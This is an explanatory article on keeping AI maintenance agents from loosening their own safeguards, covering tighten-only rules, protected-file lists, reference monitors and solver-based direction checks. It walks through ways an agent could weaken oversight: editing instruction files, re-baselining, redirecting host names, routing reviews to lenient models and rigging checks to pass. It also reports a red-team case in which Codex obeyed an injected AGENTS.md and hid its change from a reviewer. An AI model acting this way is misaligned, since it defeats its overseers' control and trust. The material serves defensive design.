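# Safety baselines that an AI maintenance agent may tighten but not loosen

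## Maintenance agents and the rule that safeguards may only be tightened

A maintenance agent is an AI agent that repairs, updates or reconfigures a running system. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and act on the results without a person directing each step. The system it maintains may be a web server or a company's build pipeline, and may include the agent's own code, prompts and memory. Most of the work is routine, such as installing security updates, restarting a crashed service or finding out why a backup failed.

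A maintenance agent encounters its own restraints in its work because most of them are files and settings on the machine it maintains. These include prompts that forbid certain actions, lists of permitted commands, firewall configurations, and tests that stop faulty releases. They also include logs, which people use to check what the agent did, but which can fill the disks the agent is supposed to keep clear. An agent with enough access to repair the system usually has enough access to edit all of these, and sometimes an edit is the correct repair, such as when a firewall blocks a legitimate update by mistake.

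The overlap appears in how researchers define what agents revise. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the software and configuration around a model whose weights stay fixed. Its table of what a harness does includes sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs. The paper's definition excludes only the final assessment of a run, and the records that determine its result, from revision. The paper calls for independent safeguards on runtime privileges as a condition of reliable deployment, but its definition leaves permissions open to revision.

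One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It takes its standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, which it also maintains. The *AGENTS.md template*, a starting version of this file, has a "Red Lines" section near the top, with rules such as confirming any destructive action that the user did not ask for. Further down are instructions for the agent to update AGENTS.md whenever it learns a lesson, and the template ends with an invitation to add rules of its own. Nothing in the template exempts the red lines from these edits.

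### From a proposed update to a changed agent

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, give a description of self-modification that makes the problem easier to place. They write the agent at step *t* as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ is the model, M its memory and context, T its tools and skills, and W its workflow, including the routing of work among several agents. In each round the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and leaves a trace of what it did. A proposal mechanism turns the trace and the feedback on it into a set of candidate updates, Δₜ. A selection policy then picks one candidate, δₜ*, or none. Two quantities inform the choice: ûₜ, an estimate of how useful a candidate is, and cₜ, the safety and authorization evidence that the system requires before it commits an update. Finally the system commits the selected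 update, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it, and the result is Aₜ₊₁, the agent that does the next round of work.

The separation between û and c matters for safeguards because an edit that makes a failing job succeed scores well on û, regardless of how it does so. Chen and colleagues say that a locally successful update has evidence of usefulness but no permission for broader reuse. They also caution that passing c shows only that an update complies with the controls represented at that step, which may leave out things that users or the system need.

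The survey counts policy records among the state that an agent can carry forward, so an update that weakens the policy from which c takes its requirements makes the test easier for later updates. Safeguards can also weaken without an obvious policy change. An observation can become an instruction, and the instruction can become authority to use a tool. For example, a memory entry recording that updates come from a certain server may, weeks later, serve as permission to contact that server.

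Strictly, the formula covers only the agent's own state, but a maintenance agent also changes what the survey calls the external environment, which includes a firewall on the host machine. The sequence of proposal, evidence and commitment still applies equally well to a firewall rule, and the rest of the arrangement depends on that sequence.

### What goes into the protected set

The protected set is all the files, settings and checks that the agent may not weaken. It holds three kinds of item.

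A red-line file is one that the agent may not edit on its own, or may only make stricter. The file of standing instructions and the script that runs the security checks are obvious candidates.

A security baseline is an approved record of the minimum security settings a system must have. Drift is any unapproved difference between that record and the live settings, which are the ones the system is running with. It can come from an attacker, a software upgrade, a technician's forgotten experiment or the agent itself. Restoring the live setting to its approved value clears a drift warning, but so does re-baselining, which replaces the approved record with the current settings. Re-baselining is normal after a planned upgrade, but it can also make an unapproved change look approved, so the record needs protection as well as the settings.

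An audit-chain check detects tampering with the log. In an audit chain, each log record contains a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content) of the record before it. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The check recomputes the hashes and compares them. Without it, the mismatch would go unnoticed, so an agent that could switch off the check could alter records without forging hashes to hide the change.

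Engineers often state a protected set's guarantees as invariants, which are properties that must hold before and after every change. For example, an invariant might be "every check that ran yesterday still runs today."

### The tighten-only rule

A tightening is a change that permits nothing new and keeps every existing check at least as strong as before. If P is the set of actions the safeguards permit before the change and P′ is the set they permit after it, a tightening requires P′ ⊆ P. A loosening permits something formerly forbidden, or removes or weakens a check. A mixed change is stricter in one respect and laxer in another, such as closing one network port while opening a different one. The direction check is the procedure that sorts proposed changes into these three classes.

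The tighten-only rule then says: the agent may apply tightenings by itself; every other change to the protected set needs a person's approval.

A change that tightens some safeguards and loosens others goes to a person, however large the gain in strictness and however small the concession. The agent's reasons are irrelevant, since the rule depends only on what the change permits and checks. The rule also applies to the agent's own earlier decisions. If the agent cuts the number of failed logins allowed from 5 to 3 during an attack, raising it back to 5 the next morning is a loosening, and the agent has to ask a person.

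*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) gives the clearest published statement of this rule. It describes an open agent runtime called Antahkarana. One of the runtime's standing invariants, "monotone tightening", lets the system make its own policy stricter autonomously, but "it may never make it looser without a human-merged change". The system can propose changes only to its own policy rules. It applies proposals that tighten the policy, holds those that loosen it for a person to merge, and closes any proposal that fails to predict its own effects.

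Soni concludes from this that "an unattended system can only converge toward caution." That holds if the system can reliably order its policies from lax to strict, and if the stricter policy is also the more cautious one in the case at hand. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, an agent that blocks its own source of security patches has tightened its network policy but may well have made the machine less safe.

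A ban on all edits is simpler than a rule that lets the agent tighten safeguards but not loosen them. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox, uses such a ban. NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest One-Command Way to Run a Self-Evolving AI Assistant* (2026) lists a read-only configuration among the controls, so the agent can neither tighten nor loosen its own policy. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write to two directories, and all other system paths are read-only. When the agent tries to reach a host that the policy does not list, the sandbox blocks the connection and refers the request to a human operator.

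Under a ban, the system refuses every write by the agent, so it doesn't need to check whether an edit tightens or loosens a safeguard. But the agent then cannot respond to a problem by tightening a safeguard, even at night when nobody is awake to do it. The tighten-only rule lets the agent do this, but requires the system to classify every edit correctly. If the system mistakes a loosening for a tightening, the edit takes effect without human review, which could not happen under a ban. A ban is probably better for some files, and the definition of a red-line file allows either rule.

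### Red lines, yellow lines and other names

Projects use different terms for red-line files, including "protected path" and "governance file". The *Repository Guidelines* for agents working on OpenClaw's source code use the term "restricted surfaces" for files that the project's ownership rules assign to security reviewers. An agent may not edit these files unless a listed owner has explicitly asked for the change or is already reviewing it.

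The term "red line" in agent guides traces to *openclaw-security-practice-guide* (2026) by SlowMist, a blockchain security company. Unusually, the guide is written for the agent. The owner pastes it into a chat with OpenClaw and asks the agent to set up the defences it describes. Others have copied the guide. A user named huamu668 reposted the full Chinese text of version 2.7 as *OpenClaw Security Guide* on ClawHub, a catalogue of OpenClaw add-ons, and the documentation for Kunpeng, Huawei's line of server processors, has closely matching entries in English. OpenClaw's own template uses the heading "Red Lines" without crediting anyone, so OpenClaw may have arrived at the phrase independently.

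SlowMist's guide applies the lines to commands. Before running a red-line command, the agent must stop and ask a person. The red-line list includes wiping disks, changing login credentials, sending keys or passwords to outside machines, creating user accounts, and obeying installation instructions hidden in someone else's documents. The agent may run a yellow-line command without asking, but it must record the time, the full command, the reason and the result in that day's memory file. Yellow-line commands include restarting a known service and running anything with administrator rights through `sudo`.

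Despite the shared vocabulary, SlowMist's scheme differs from the tighten-only rule because it sorts commands by how dangerous they are, regardless of whether they tighten or loosen a safeguard. Changing a firewall rule is yellow whether the change opens a port or closes one. Changing the permissions on OpenClaw's core files is red even if the new permissions are narrower. In version 2.7, the agent may unlock the script that runs the nightly security audit, edit it and lock it again as a yellow-line operation that requires a log entry but no approval. If a tighten-only rule protected that script, the agent could add a check to it but would need a person's approval to remove one.

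SlowMist acknowledges that its list cannot be complete, because Linux offers countless ways to do the same damage. The fallback is "when in doubt, treat it as a red line", but the model decides whether there is doubt. SlowMist warns in its guide that a model that reads the rules too literally may catch the familiar command for erasing a disk's contents and miss another command with the same effect. Kunpeng's documentation describes the opposite default, an allowlist, where a person must approve any command not on the list.

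### A shop's nightly agent

In this invented example, a small online shop runs a maintenance agent every night. The agent installs software updates, checks the backup, and runs 12 security checks whose results the owner reads in the morning. One check compares the live settings with the security baseline, and another verifies the audit chain. The owner has put the following safeguards in the protected set.

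| Safeguard | Approved setting | Example of a tightening | Example of a loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections | Three hosts only: payments, packages, backup | Remove a host | Add a host |
| Account lockout | After 5 failed logins | After 3 | After 10 |
| Log retention | 90 days | 120 days | 30 days |
| Nightly checks | 12 | Add a thirteenth | Drop one, or make it always pass |

One night the package update fails. The packages host still responds, but it now redirects the shop's server to a separate host to download the files. The firewall blocks the connection because that host is not among the three it allows. The update contains a security fix. The owner is asleep, and the agent's task is to update the software.

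The agent could do any of these things:

- record the failure, leave the old version running and report it in the morning;
- try again later in the night, in case the packages host goes back to serving the files itself;
- look for the same files on one of the three permitted hosts;
- send the owner a request to add the download host, and wait;
- switch off the shop feature that depends on the outdated package until the update goes through;
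- add the download host to the list, install the update and leave the new entry in place;
- add the host, install the update and remove the entry afterwards;
- replace the three named hosts with a pattern that matches any server belonging to the package supplier;
- fetch the files by way of the backup host, which the firewall already permits;
- change the nightly check that reports failed updates, so that it treats this failure as expected;
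- add the host and then re-baseline, so that the approved record shows four hosts.

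## Choosing which files, settings and checks to protect

An owner could choose a protected set by going through the machine and marking everything that looks like a safeguard. That would find the firewall rules and the security-check script, but probably not the ordinary-looking files on which both depend. It is more reliable to start from a harm and work backwards:

1. Name the harm to prevent, as specifically as possible. "Customer records leave the server for a machine the owner did not choose" is specific enough to work with, and "a security breach" is not.
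2. Find the check that prevents the harm, and the verdict it returns, such as allow or block.
3. Trace back to everything that can change that verdict: the check's code, its inputs, its thresholds, its exception lists, its schedule, and the list of protected items itself.
4. Cross out whatever the agent has no means of changing.

Step 4 ensures that the trace ends. A firewall depends on the operating system's kernel, which depends on the compiler that built it, but an agent with no access to the kernel can't use it to bypass the firewall. The list therefore includes whatever denies the agent that access, usually the permissions of the account it runs under, instead of the kernel.

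In symbols, a check's verdict on an action *a* is

v = f(a; x₁, …, xₙ)

where the x's are the files and settings the check depends on. An item xᵢ belongs in the protected set if the agent can write to it and some change to it would turn "block" into "allow" for at least one action.

Here, "verdict" means the result of a single check, which can differ from the final outcome. Suppose the agent also manages a second firewall, at the shop's hosting company, with the same three permitted hosts. If the agent switches off one firewall, the other still blocks the same traffic. An owner who looked only at outcomes would therefore leave both unprotected, and the agent could switch off one this month and the other the next.

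### Tracing the shop's outbound-host rule

In the shop, the harm is customer records being sent to an unknown machine, and the check is that the firewall compares each destination with the three permitted hosts.

| What can change the verdict | In the shop | A change that would let a connection out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The firewall program and the script that loads its rules | The script skips the final "block everything else" rule |
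| Inputs | The rule file, and the files that turn host names into addresses | The packages host's name now leads to another machine |
| Thresholds | How broadly each entry matches | A pattern replaces an exact name |
| Exceptions | Accounts exempt from the rule | The download runs under an exempt account |
| Schedule | The startup setting that loads the rules | The rules don't load after a restart |
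| The protected list | The file that names all of the above | The rule file's entry disappears |

A quick list is most likely to omit the file that maps names to addresses. Firewalls generally compare numeric addresses, so any names in the rule file have to be looked up. On Linux, that lookup normally checks `/etc/hosts` before querying a name server. If the shop's script looks up the names as it loads the rules, one new line in `/etc/hosts` can point the packages host's name to a different machine. The rule file still contains the same three names, so comparing it with the security baseline shows no difference.

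An encrypted connection to the wrong machine would normally fail because that machine lacks the right certificate. This only protects programs that check certificates, so the settings for those checks belong on the list too. OpenParallax's *File Protection*, which documents an agent runtime with fixed protection levels for files, lists `/etc/hosts` and the file that sets the machine's name servers among those the agent may read but not change.

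The trace also shows a gap in the check. The firewall would correctly let the agent fetch the failed update through the backup host. But if the agent's login there lets it set up forwarding, it can reach any machine without changing anything in the table. The remedy is to restrict that login to storing and retrieving backups, because protecting the firewall can't prevent this.

### The list has to contain itself

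If the agent can edit the list of protected items, it can delete an entry and then edit the file that entry protected. Neither edit changes anything that is protected at the time. So the list must include itself. Under the tighten-only rule, the agent may still add entries, but only a person may remove them.

OpenParallax takes this further by building its default list into the program, so there is no separate file to edit. The prompt for the language model that evaluates risky actions is also built in. Users can't switch off an entry on the default list; to give the agent access to listed data, they have to move the data somewhere else. They can't extend the list either, so the shop's owner could not add the nightly check script to it. The program file also needs protection, because an agent that could replace the program could replace the list.

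### Three requirements for whatever enforces the list

The idea of a reference monitor goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the part of a system that permits or refuses each attempt by a program to reach a file or other resource. It must be invoked on every attempt, tamper-proof, and small enough for someone to verify that it works. A list of protected files is only data, so these requirements apply to the list together with the software that enforces it.

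A list of protected files works only if every write to those files is checked. OpenParallax runs its file check before anything else, but it works out which files a shell command would change by looking for redirects and for copy, move and delete commands. This misses a program that writes to a file from inside its own code, though later layers may still stop it. OpenParallax also leaves blocked attempts out of its audit log, so an owner reading the log would not learn that the agent had tried to change its guardrails.

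Tamper-proofing covers everything in the first column of the table, including the protected list and the software that enforces it. An exact list of files is useless if the agent can restart that software with different options.

*Small enough to verify.* Anderson's requirement applies to the mechanism, so a list of a thousand protected paths can meet it if the code that compares paths is short. For example, Soni used a program to check all 291 reachable states of a small model of a runtime's core, and it found none in which an action bypassed the control point. To confirm that the program could detect a violation, Soni also ran it on a deliberately broken model, where it found the violation in four steps. Soni acknowledges that the model excludes the learned component that scores how risky an action looks. Several products use a language model to decide whether a write to a protected file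 is acceptable. Its decisions may be right nearly every time, but nobody can check all the possible ones, so this approach doesn't meet Anderson's requirement.

### Why instruction files belong in the set

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md complicates the trace because the model reads it but no firewall does. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries to do, while the software around the model decides what to permit. If that software enforced every safeguard, an instruction file could stay outside the protected set.

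Many safeguards depend on what an instruction file says. The red lines in OpenClaw's AGENTS.md exist only as text, so only the model enforces them, and it relies mainly on that file to do so. Instruction files can also affect software checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code has an "auto" mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so an edit to that file could change which actions it allows.

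NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team put a malicious software library into a small project and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change a greeting. When the library ran during the build, it created its own AGENTS.md. Codex treated the file as trusted project instructions, made a change nobody had asked for, and tried to keep it out of the summary a reviewer would read.

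OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little to the risk from a compromised library. That is fair, since the attacker was already running code in the build environment and the library would probably ship with the finished program anyway. But the agent's change becomes part of the project's own code and would remain there after someone found and removed the library, and the reviewer would have received a misleading account of the change.

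In this case, protection would have had to cover more than the agent's own editing tool, because the library wrote the file. It would also have had to cover the creation of new files, because the file did not exist before.

Protecting AGENTS.md is difficult because agents also use it to record what they learn. Splitting the file solves much of this problem. OpenParallax keeps guardrails and the agent's identity in two files that the agent can't change. Definitions of sub-agents and scheduled tasks are in two others, which the agent may edit only after a language model has evaluated the edit. Memory and user preferences are in a third pair, where a lighter check for attacks is enough. Configuration, policy files and the audit log are in a fourth tier that the agent can neither read nor write. If OpenClaw's template had put its red lines in a separate file, the agent could have kept recording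 lessons without being able to change the red lines.

### Listing what the agent may not write, or only what it may

Most protected sets are deny lists, in which the agent may change anything not named. Ouroboros, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, has one of the more unusual. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe its "constitution", a document of numbered principles that the system reloads from disk on every pass through a task. The agent can't delete or demote the first five:

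- P0, Agency: the agent acts on its own initiative, but may not use this to get round the review of changes, and the operator can always shut it down, roll it back or replace it.
- P1, Continuity: the agent keeps one unbroken history, and the system never silently cuts the constitution or core prompts from what the model reads.
- P2, Meta-over-Patch: the agent fixes classes of error, and not just symptoms.
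- P3, Immune Integrity: several models review every self-modification.
- P4, Self-Creation: the agent may rewrite its code and prompts, but the constitutional core stays protected.

P4 makes the core protect itself, as a protected list should. P1 covers rules that are lost when a long prompt is cut to fit the model's input limit, as sometimes happens. A list of files would miss this problem because the rule's file is still intact. P2 is good practice, but it is hard to name a harm it prevents, so the trace would probably not have identified it.

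An agent can weaken a principle without changing its wording, by changing the files and settings that put it into practice. Razzhigaev and colleagues list prompts, tests, tools, model routes, review rules and recovery paths as places where a change can weaken control. A model route is the setting that decides which model does which job. If the agent sent reviews to a more lenient model, review would be weaker, even though P3's wording would be the same and several models would still review every change. Ouroboros therefore treats a change to routing as an audited configuration change.

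The owner also picks one of three modes for changes to the agent's own code. *Light* blocks them all, *advanced* permits ordinary edits but protects governance files, and *pro* permits edits to governance files too, after review. The reviewers are models, so in *pro* mode a change that loosens a baseline could take effect without a person's approval, which the tighten-only rule would not allow. The spending limit is outside the agent, and a supervisor program acts on the operator's stop command before the agent receives it. These are two of the stronger controls, and neither is on any list.

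Soni uses the opposite method, listing the only things the agent may write. The part of the runtime that proposes improvements must use a restricted format, which can express a threshold or a blocked category but can't refer to the software that evaluates proposals. It therefore can't propose a change to that software, even if its reasoning is bad or its evidence is misleading. NemoClaw takes the same approach less precisely, with two writable directories.

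*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends fail-safe defaults, a general principle under which a system bases access on permission rather than exclusion. For a maintenance agent, this means listing what it may change and protecting everything else. If the owner leaves a necessary directory off that list, a job fails and the owner finds out the next morning. With a deny list, the agent can change a forgotten file such as `/etc/hosts` without anyone noticing.

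Soni's improver only changes policy rules, so its list of writable items can be very short. The shop's agent installs software, and one update may replace hundreds of files in many directories and run installation scripts with administrator rights. A list broad enough for that may include files that affect the firewall's verdict, so the owner would still have to run the trace on it. A list of writable items is the better choice for an agent with a narrow job, but a general maintenance agent will probably need a list of protected items as well.

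GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes separate protected-file and allowed-file settings for agents that propose code changes. The two checks run independently and a change has to pass both, so putting a protected file on the allowed list doesn't unlock it.

### What current coding agents protect

Coding agents maintain software projects, so their default lists show what vendors consider worth protecting. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* has the shortest of the three lists below.

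| Product | Instruction files at the top level | Other protected items | A write to a protected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and others | Lists of software dependencies, the file that assigns reviewers, the README, every top-level directory whose name begins with a dot | Fails by default; the owner can have it open a request for a person, or allow it |
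| Claude Code | Neither CLAUDE.md nor AGENTS.md | `.git`, `.claude`, editor settings, shell startup files, package-manager settings, files that run checks before a commit | Depends on the mode: ask the user, ask the classifier, refuse or allow |
| Codex, default sandbox | AGENTS.md not listed | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` and everything under them | Fails, because the paths are read-only |

All three products protect the directory that holds their own settings, or the workflow files in GitHub's case, so each list partly protects itself. Claude Code checks protected paths before it consults the permission rules in its settings files, so a rule there can't approve writes to them in advance. Codex is a little more flexible. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer system of permission profiles, a profile based on the standard workspace profile keeps `.codex` read-only unless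 the user explicitly overrides this.

The products differ on whether to protect instruction files. GitHub protects them because a misled agent could otherwise change how later agents behave. Anthropic and OpenAI leave the top-level files off their lists. This is convenient for developers who want the agent to update those files, but it leaves open the route that NVIDIA's red team used. The lists also differ in how they treat directories that don't exist yet. Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` when they exist as directories, so the documented rule doesn't stop anything from creating them. GitHub's rule covers names that begin with a dot, so it applies to new directories automatically.

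Claude Code's permission modes matter as much as its list of protected paths. On several paid plans, terminal sessions start in auto mode, where the classifier decides whether to allow writes to protected paths and the user may never be asked. The mode that skips permission checks allows these writes, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. The closest match for an unattended agent like the shop's is the mode that refuses any action not approved in advance and also refuses writes to protected paths.

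### Where the minimum settings come from

The trace identifies which settings to protect, and official baselines help with choosing their values, which the trace doesn't provide. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one set of baselines in 2020, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B). An organisation first rates the potential damage from a loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings sets the system's impact level. Each level has a starting set of controls, which are requirements such as limiting failed logins, keeping audit records and protecting those records from alteration.

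The organisation then tailors the baseline. It can drop controls that don't apply to the system, substitute compensating controls for ones it can't use, fill in values that NIST leaves open, and add controls of its own. It must record its reasons, and it can't drop a control for convenience. Under a tighten-only rule, the agent could add a control by itself. Dropping a control would need a person, and so would substituting one, because a substitution often tightens some protections and loosens others.

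NIST's control on failed logins leaves the number of allowed attempts blank. The CIS Benchmarks, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, often fill in such blanks for particular products. Volunteer experts agree on each recommendation and assign it to a level. Level 1 settings should improve security without much disruption, and Level 2 settings are for systems where security matters enough to accept some loss of function. The Windows benchmarks recommend locking an account after five or fewer failed attempts, so the shop's limit of five would pass. They exclude zero because it turns the lockout off.

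These baselines are a good starting point for the approved record, and they save the owner from inventing numbers. CIS recommends restrictive permissions for some system files that other checks rely on, such as password and scheduler files on Linux. The owner still needs the trace, because no general standard can include a script that one shop's owner wrote.

### How large the set should be

If the protected set leaves out even one item that can reverse the verdict, the gap is easy to miss, and the rest of the list gives the owner confidence without much protection. A set that is too large makes the agent keep stopping to ask for approval, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for letting Codex work freely within fixed limits.

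GitHub's default protections are broad. They cover even the README and the changelog, because agents often read such files as context, and GitHub's own example of how to make exceptions removes protection from AGENTS.md, the changelog and two directories. GitHub also offers a single setting that permits changes to every protected file, but an exception for one file is much better. Claude Code has a similar shortcut. When it prompts the user about a write to its own settings directory, one of the options permits all further writes there for the rest of the session.

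Leaving something out of the protected set is a worse error than protecting too much, because nobody complains about a missing entry. But that doesn't justify protecting everything. GitHub's defaults would protect the shop's lists of software dependencies, which an agent whose main job is updates has to change most nights. The owner would do better to leave those lists out and protect the setting that controls where packages may come from and the check that verifies their signatures. Those two rarely need to change, and they guard against malicious updates.

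## Deciding whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard

Once the owner has chosen the protected set, the tighten-only rule depends on the direction check. If the check mistakes a loosening for a tightening, the agent weakens a safeguard without anyone knowing. The opposite mistake is much less serious, because a person only has to review a harmless edit. A good direction check therefore applies an edit only when it can show that the edit is a tightening, and sends everything else to a person.

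### Putting safeguards in order

For safeguards that permit or refuse actions, the order is the subset test from the definition of a tightening. If Allow(P) is the set of actions that policy P permits, a new policy is at least as strict as the old one when

Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old)

Other safeguards look for trouble and report it, and for these the sets go the other way round. Let Flag(C) be the set of situations in which check C raises an alarm. A new version of the check is at least as strong when

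Flag(old) ⊆ Flag(new)

A change must pass both tests to count as a tightening. For example, the shop's agent could leave the firewall alone but edit the nightly check to treat a failed update as expected. This edit does not change Allow, but it removes a case from Flag, so it is a loosening.

This order is transitive, so if Monday's policy is at least as strict as Sunday's, and Tuesday's is at least as strict as Monday's, then Tuesday's is at least as strict as Sunday's. A series of tightenings therefore can't add up to a loosening, but this only helps if the direction check examines every write. An agent could add the download host to the firewall's allowlist, install the update and then remove the entry. The first write loosens the firewall, but comparing the rules from before and after the whole sequence would show no difference.

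For a numerical threshold, the direction depends on what the number triggers.

| Setting | What the number triggers | Stricter direction | A catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins before lockout | The account locks | Down | In Windows, zero turns the lockout off |
| Minimum password length | The system refuses shorter passwords | Up | Some programs ignore characters past a limit |
| Disk-usage alert | The owner gets a warning | Down | At 0% the warning never stops, and the owner ignores it |
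| Days of log retention | The system deletes older records | Up for auditing, down for privacy | The two purposes conflict |

Software can't determine from the number alone whether raising a threshold tightens or loosens a safeguard. The owner has to record which direction tightens it for each threshold, and the range in which that holds.

An edit that changes several settings at once tightens the safeguard only if none of them becomes laxer. In symbols, (s₁′, …, sₙ′) is at least as strict as (s₁, …, sₙ) when each sᵢ′ is at least as strict as sᵢ.

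### Changes that have no direction

Some pairs of policies can't be ranked by strictness. Suppose one firewall allows connections only to the payments and packages hosts, and another only to the payments and backup hosts. Each allows a connection that the other blocks. Further analysis can't settle which is stricter, because that depends on which host someone would rather keep closed.

A points system could be used to classify mixed changes. The owner might award two points for a lower lockout threshold, subtract one for every 30 days cut from log retention, and let the agent apply any change with a positive total. But the weights would be guesses, and the agent could offset a loosening with tightenings elsewhere. The easiest tightenings to make are those with no practical effect, such as blocking a host that nobody uses. The tighten-only rule avoids these problems by sending every mixed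 change to a person, who can at least ask what the loosening is for.

When a change tightens some settings and loosens others, the agent can often apply the stricter part immediately and ask for approval only for the laxer part. This doesn't work when the parts depend on each other. For example, to move a service from one port to another, the agent has to close the old port and open the new one. If it only closes the old port, the service goes offline.

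### Four changes to the shop

If the agent removes the payments host from the firewall's list of allowed hosts, the new list is a subset of the old one, so the change counts as a tightening. The direction check measures only strictness, not whether a change is sensible, so the agent may apply this one without asking even though it stops customers from paying.

Suppose the agent replaces the packages host, `packages.example.com`, with `*.example.com`, where the asterisk stands for any run of characters. This loosens the safeguard, because the old name still matches and so do countless others. Replacing the host with `*.packages.example.com` is a mixed change. It admits `eu.packages.example.com` but shuts out `packages.example.com` itself, because the pattern requires a dot before "packages".

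Suppose a change would lock accounts after 3 failed logins instead of 5, but keep logs for 60 days instead of 90. The lockout becomes stricter and the retention laxer, so the change is mixed and needs a person's approval. Splitting works well here because the agent can lower the lockout threshold tonight and ask about the logs in the morning.

The shop's table of safeguards treats extending log retention from three months to 365 days as a tightening. That is right for auditing, since an owner who discovers a break-in after six months still has the records. But the logs probably contain customers' network addresses and the pages they looked at, and a thief who copied them would get a year of this data instead of three months. If the protected set includes privacy as well as auditing, both lengthening and shortening retention are mixed changes. The owner could keep customer data out of the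 audit log, so that longer retention has little effect on privacy. Otherwise, the owner could set a maximum as well as a minimum and let the agent choose any value between them.

American constitutional law has a well-known version of this problem. In *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let many Puerto Ricans in New York vote without passing an English literacy test. On the "ratchet" reading of the majority opinion, Congress may extend the rights that courts have recognised under the Fourteenth Amendment but may not dilute them, which is roughly a tighten-only rule for rights. Justice Harlan objected in dissent that if Congress has discretion to define the amendment's guarantees, he saw no reason it could not use that discretion to dilute them. The difficulty is greatest when people's interests conflict. The plaintiffs in *Morgan* were already registered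 to vote in New York City, and each additional voter makes an existing vote count for slightly less. Someone has to decide whether such a law extends voting rights or dilutes them, and the shop's owner has to make the same kind of decision about the logs.

### Why comparing the text fails

The simplest direction check would compare the text of the two files, counting a new restriction as a tightening and a deleted one as a loosening. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers who used similar checks. Their scripts searched access policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a resource to the public. Backes and colleagues call such checks helpful but unsound, because they don't fully account for how the rules work together and so can pass a policy they should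 fail. Other customers tried to test every possible request but soon found that there were too many.

**Rule order.** In many firewalls, the first rule that matches a connection determines whether it is allowed. Suppose a rule blocking port 25, which carries mail, stands above a rule permitting all connections to the backup host. If the agent swaps the two, the file contains the same lines, but mail can now reach the backup host. In AWS's policy language, order has no effect and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so the same swap would change nothing.

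**Exceptions and conditions.** Adding a condition to an allow rule tightens it, but adding the same condition to a deny rule loosens it. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, a policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own username as owner. The new version removes that condition, so people can stop each other's servers. Backes and colleagues give a subtler case, in which two policies for a message queue both appear to accept messages only from one named source. One of them uses a condition beginning with "ForAllValues", which checks the source only when a request names one, so anyone who leaves the source out can send messages to the queue.

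When the default is to refuse, deleting an allow rule tightens the safeguard. But a firewall with no rules loaded on a typical Linux machine lets everything through, so deleting the entire rule file is about the largest loosening possible. Errors can also loosen a safeguard. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar, an open-source language for access policies, ignores any policy that causes an error when it runs. A broken "forbid" policy therefore no longer blocks the requests it was written to block.

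Suppose the agent adds a rule that forbids every program on the server to write to the log directory. The change passes the text comparison because it adds a restriction, and it passes the subset test on permissions because Allow(new) is smaller than Allow(old). But the server stops keeping records, and the audit-chain check may still report that the old ones are intact.

The remedy is to set a lower bound. Let L be the set of actions that the safeguards themselves need, such as writing to the log, running the nightly checks and sending the owner the results. A change of permissions then counts as a tightening only when

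L ⊆ Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old)

Backes and colleagues describe both upper and lower bounds on the permissions a policy grants. In one of their lower-bound examples, GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, uses their tool to confirm that a new customer's policy grants the permissions the service needs. AWS also has a check for policies that would let someone stop or delete its activity log. That check catches an agent that gains permission to switch off the logger, but detecting a rule that blocks the logger's own writes requires a lower bound.

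### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Comparing what two policies permit, instead of how they are written, requires a tool that can reason about all possible requests at once. An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") does this. It takes a formula about things like numbers and strings, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The comparison goes as follows:

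1. Translate each rule into a condition on a request. "Permit the packages host" becomes *h* = "packages.example.com", where *h* is the destination.
2. Combine the conditions in the way the policy language does. Where a deny rule always wins, a policy becomes (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …), with the A's for allow rules and the D's for deny rules. Call the two results Old and New.
3. Ask the solver for a request that satisfies New ∧ ¬Old, which is a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.
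4. If the solver proves that no such request exists, then Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old). If it finds one, the change permits something new, and the request is the evidence.
5. Swap Old and New and ask again.

For the shop's change to `*.example.com`, step 3 might produce `x.example.com`. For the dropped host, step 3 finds nothing, and step 5 returns the payments host. The two answers together give four possible verdicts:

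| Does the new policy allow something the old one refused? | Does it refuse something the old one allowed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| No | Yes | Tightening |
| Yes | No | Loosening |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed |

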